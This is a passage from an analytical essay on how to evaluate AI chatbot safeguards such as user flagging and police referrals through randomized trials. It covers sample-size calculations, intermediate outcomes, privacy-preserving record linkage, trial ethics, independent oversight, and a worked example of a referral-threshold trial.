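An AI company would find the linking harder because it may know only a user's email address, whereas the Colorado researchers matched children by name, date of birth and gender. If the company checked users' identities to evaluate its safeguards, the evaluation would itself widen surveillance. Linking also creates a file of people the company once suspected of planning violence, and a leak could ruin their lives.

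An independent body could reduce these risks by holding the names. The company would give it the users' identities and trial groups, hospitals would supply the outcomes, and researchers would receive a file without names. Neither the company nor the police would learn what happened to any individual. If the body could match only 60% of people in each group to hospital records, the trial would need about 1.7 times as many participants. It would be worse if people were easier to match after a police visit, because their injuries would then be more likely to appear in the data.

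Researchers could randomize cities and compare their total injuries, which would avoid linking individual users to injury records. But most injuries in a city have nothing to do with a chatbot, so even a large effect on flagged users could be undetectable in the totals.

### How many people does a trial need?

The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

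Here *p*₁ is the share of people who come to harm without the safeguard and *p*₂ the share with it. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect.

If 1 in 100 people experience harm without the safeguard and the safeguard reduces that rate by 20%, then *p*₁ is 0.01, *p*₂ is 0.008, and the trial needs about 35,000 people per group.

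| Harm without the safeguard | People per group to detect a 20% fall | People per group to detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 35,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 353,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 471,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35 million | 4.7 million |

For rare harms, the formula simplifies to about 353/*p*₁ for a 20% fall. The trial therefore needs about 350 harmed people in the comparison group, whether that group has 35,000 people or 35 million. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.5% for new claims, which would raise a group of 35,000 to about 59,000.

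Trials of this size are possible for some harms. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian social media platform. If a company split that many users evenly into two groups, it could detect a 20% fall in a harm that affects about 1 in 11,000 of them.

If a trial includes every user, the safeguard will never affect most of them. Suppose a new threshold changes the response to only a tenth of the people who go on to cause harm. A 20% reduction in harm among that tenth is a 2% reduction overall, and detecting it takes about 110 times as many participants as detecting a 20% reduction overall. A company should therefore enroll only people whom the two policies would treat differently, which is another reason to randomize within a band.

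### When can a more common outcome stand in?

Researchers often measure something that happens sooner or more often than death or serious injury. In Nairobi, doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. Among patients Penda later reached by phone, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer errors should lead to healthier patients, but the trial couldn't confirm this.

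An intermediate outcome can reasonably replace a rare one if earlier trials have shown that changing the first also changes the second. The response to a flag must also have no other important effect on the rare outcome, and it must not change how people record the intermediate one. A correlation between the two outcomes isn't enough. REACH VET increased the number of appointments patients kept but had no detectable effect on suicides.

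Most tests of chatbot safeguards do not measure outcomes in people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used simulated conversations in which a chatbot's replies had become worrying. Replacing the first worrying reply with a calmer one made the chatbot's next reply safer. A company could use this result to choose which responses to test on people, but the simulation included no real patients, so it could not show whether the change improved their health.

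*Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes a lesson-planning tool whose developers reviewed lessons that teachers made with it after launch. The reviews tested whether the classifier labeled lessons correctly, but did not measure whether it protected pupils.

Kelly, Franz and colleagues reviewed research on how chatbots respond to users who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and called for studies that follow what happens to people afterwards. They also found that no chatbot suggested, unprompted, that someone limit the user's access to guns, medications or sharp objects. A trial could add that suggestion and ask families whether they had locked any of these away. Locking them away would be a better intermediate outcome than clicks on a hotline link, because it makes a means of suicide harder to reach.

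### Reading four measures together

Evaluators can often distinguish prevention from wider surveillance by combining four measures, but not by using any one alone. Two of them, flags and independently sampled prevalence, come from the service itself. The other two are external outcomes and displacement. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's prevalence estimates stay comparable when enforcement thresholds change and correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

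Each entry below is a difference from a comparison group, not a change from last year.

| Flags | Sampled prevalence | External outcomes | Displacement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | None found | More surveillance, with no sign of prevention |
| Up | Flat or down | Down | None found | Wider detection probably prevented harm |
| Flat | Flat | Down | None found | Better use of the same number of flags |
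| Down | Down | Down | None found | The response probably discouraged people from trying |
| Down | Down | Flat | Up | The behavior moved elsewhere |
| Down | Flat | Flat | None found | The system misses more cases or raises fewer false alarms |
| Up | Up | Up | Any | The response may be making things worse |

The top row indicates net-widening only if the study was large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit. If a company tests a threshold on 10,000 people and the harm affects 1 in 10,000, outcomes will look flat whether or not the threshold prevents harm. "Flat" should mean that the interval around the estimate excludes any benefit large enough to justify the extra flags.

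A British hospital recorded the pattern in the second row. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a system that monitors patients' vital signs and alerts a rapid response team. After the hospital introduced it, alerts rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The team also gave more fluids, antibiotics and drugs to open the airways, which could plausibly explain how more alerts would save lives. But the study compared two periods with no control group, so some other improvement at the hospital may explain the fall in deaths.

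The Colorado trial fits the third row on the two measures it has, because investigations held steady and injuries fell. It shows that a scoring system can reduce injuries without increasing investigations.

Displacement matters most when external outcomes are flat or unknown, because hospital records already include injuries caused by users who moved to other services.

### Is it wrong to withhold a response?

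The obvious objection to these trials is that someone in the comparison group might die because a company chose not to act. On a social network, other people could be harmed too, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit the gaps in moderation. A company can make exploitation harder by keeping each user's group secret and fixed, but this doesn't adequately address the danger to other people.

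Medical researchers have the same problem, and they usually randomize patients only if experts are undecided about which treatment is better. Under this rule, no company could randomly decide whether to report a user who names a victim and describes the gun he has just bought. But OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to report the teenager in Texas. In a case like that, nobody knows whether a police visit is the safer choice, so a trial wouldn't withhold something known to work.

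For some users, experts will agree that doing nothing is unacceptable but disagree about what to do. A company can then randomly assign each of these users one of the proposed responses. For suicidal adults, it might compare alerting a trusted contact with having a counselor call. This design can't estimate what would happen without a response, but that limitation is reasonable when the alternative is leaving people alone in a crisis.

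Limited staff can also justify a trial. If counselors can call only 500 of 1,000 flagged users with similar scores this week, choosing them at random is at least as fair as choosing them alphabetically, and the same number miss out either way.

Consent is harder to resolve. In the Indian experiment, users consented through the platform's terms of service. That may be enough when a company changes which videos people see, but it is hardly enough when the company might send police to their homes. Yet researchers can't realistically ask someone who may be planning an attack for permission to study whether reporting him works. An ethics committee would have to decide whether the trial could go ahead without individual consent, and it should do so before anyone is enrolled. Yale's ethics board approved the two Nextdoor studies months after each experiment had started. A delay like that would matter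 more in a trial of referrals to police than it does for a filter on rude comments.

A company that lowers its referral threshold for everyone instead of running a trial is still experimenting on users. It exposes everyone newly flagged to a response whose effects it doesn't know, and without a comparison group it may never learn them.

### Who should run the evaluation?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's rules, under which an internal group judges whether a product's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Such a group has the best access to information, but its members work for the company that wants to release the product.

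Outside researchers need enough control to publish a disappointing result. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but Grüning and Katsaros controlled the analysis and the decision to publish, whatever they found. Nextdoor could review the paper only to check its description of the platform and to keep confidential information out. Neither author took money from the company. In the Nairobi study, by contrast, OpenAI supplied the model behind the tool, paid for the research and took part in the analysis. The doctors who judged the errors didn't know which group a visit came from. That guards against some bias, but not against bias from choices about what to analyze.

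Auditors of a flagging system would also need access to a random sample of unflagged conversations, a log of every change to the classifier or threshold, and the original list of who was in which group. With all three, they could make it possible for readers to check a document like OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report.

### A trial of a new police-referral threshold

Suppose five companies, each as large as the one in the earlier referral example, are deciding whether to adopt a looser criterion for calling the police. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a sensible order for high-risk features, with a silent run first and then a limited rollout with stopping criteria fixed in advance. In the silent run, the companies would estimate how many people the looser criterion adds without referring those people to the police, while still referring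 cases that meet the old criterion.

**Population.** The trial would enroll adults whose cases meet the new criterion but not the old one, in countries where an independent body can link health and police records. It would exclude cases where experienced reviewers agreed that the person needed an immediate police visit or that a referral would be absurd. In the earlier example, the looser criterion added 770 people a year at one company, so five companies could enroll up to 3,850 a year.

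**Comparison.** The company would report a randomly chosen half of these people to the police. For the other half, the comparison group, it would restrict the account and have a trained counselor contact the user. Each person would be in the same group at all five companies. If new evidence of an attack appeared, reviewers would call the police at once, whichever group the person was in, but the analysis would still count that person in the original group. Otherwise the comparison group would lose its most dangerous members and look safer than it was.

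Referrals might also affect people outside the trial, for example by taking up officers' time. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, shows how to test for such spillover. It first randomized 179 physicians into two groups. In one group, it randomly gave some patients access to a medical chatbot, and in the other, no patient had access. Comparing the patients without access in the two groups shows whether the physicians' exposure to the chatbot changed the care of patients who never used it. The companies could similarly choose some police districts at random and make no referrals under the looser criterion there. Comparing those districts with the rest would show whether the referrals made officers slower to answer ordinary emergency calls.

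The researchers would fix the outcomes in advance. The main outcome would be whether, within a year, the person died, needed hospital treatment for an injury, or committed a violent offense that a victim or witness reported. Arrests for the messages themselves would not count. Unlike Grimon and Mills, the researchers would count from the first day, because the referrals concern imminent danger and leaving out the first month would miss many of the attacks the referrals are supposed to prevent.

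If 10% of the comparison group had one of these outcomes, the trial would need about 3,200 people per group to detect a 20% fall. One company would take more than eight years to enroll that many, while five would take about 20 months, plus a year of follow-up. A trial of that size would still be too small to measure an effect on murders.

To measure harm to flagged people, researchers would count nights in custody, arrests that led to no charge, involuntary hospitalizations, and injuries during police visits in both groups. Interviewers who didn't know which group a person was in would ask whether they had lost a job or a place at school, or moved to another chatbot. Before enrolling anyone, the companies would publish how much of this harm they would accept for each injury prevented. The trial couldn't measure whether the policy frightened other users into silence, because users in both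 groups would have heard about it. A staged launch across countries, with independently sampled conversations, would be a better way to study that.

**Stopping rule.** An independent board would examine the results once, when half of the expected outcomes had occurred. It would end the trial if the difference between the groups had a p-value below 0.005 in either direction. Otherwise, the trial would continue, and the final analysis would use a limit of 0.048. Together, these limits keep the chance of finding a difference when none exists at about 5%. The board would pause referrals immediately if a police visit led to a death or serious injury.

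An attack by someone in the comparison group would create strong pressure to stop the trial. If 1% of participants would attack someone, as in the earlier example, and referrals worked no better than counselors, each group would include about 32 attackers. Before the trial, the board should say publicly that it expects attacks in both groups, and that each one will prompt a case review but won't automatically end the trial. Otherwise the first attack would probably decide the policy, regardless of which response prevented more attacks.
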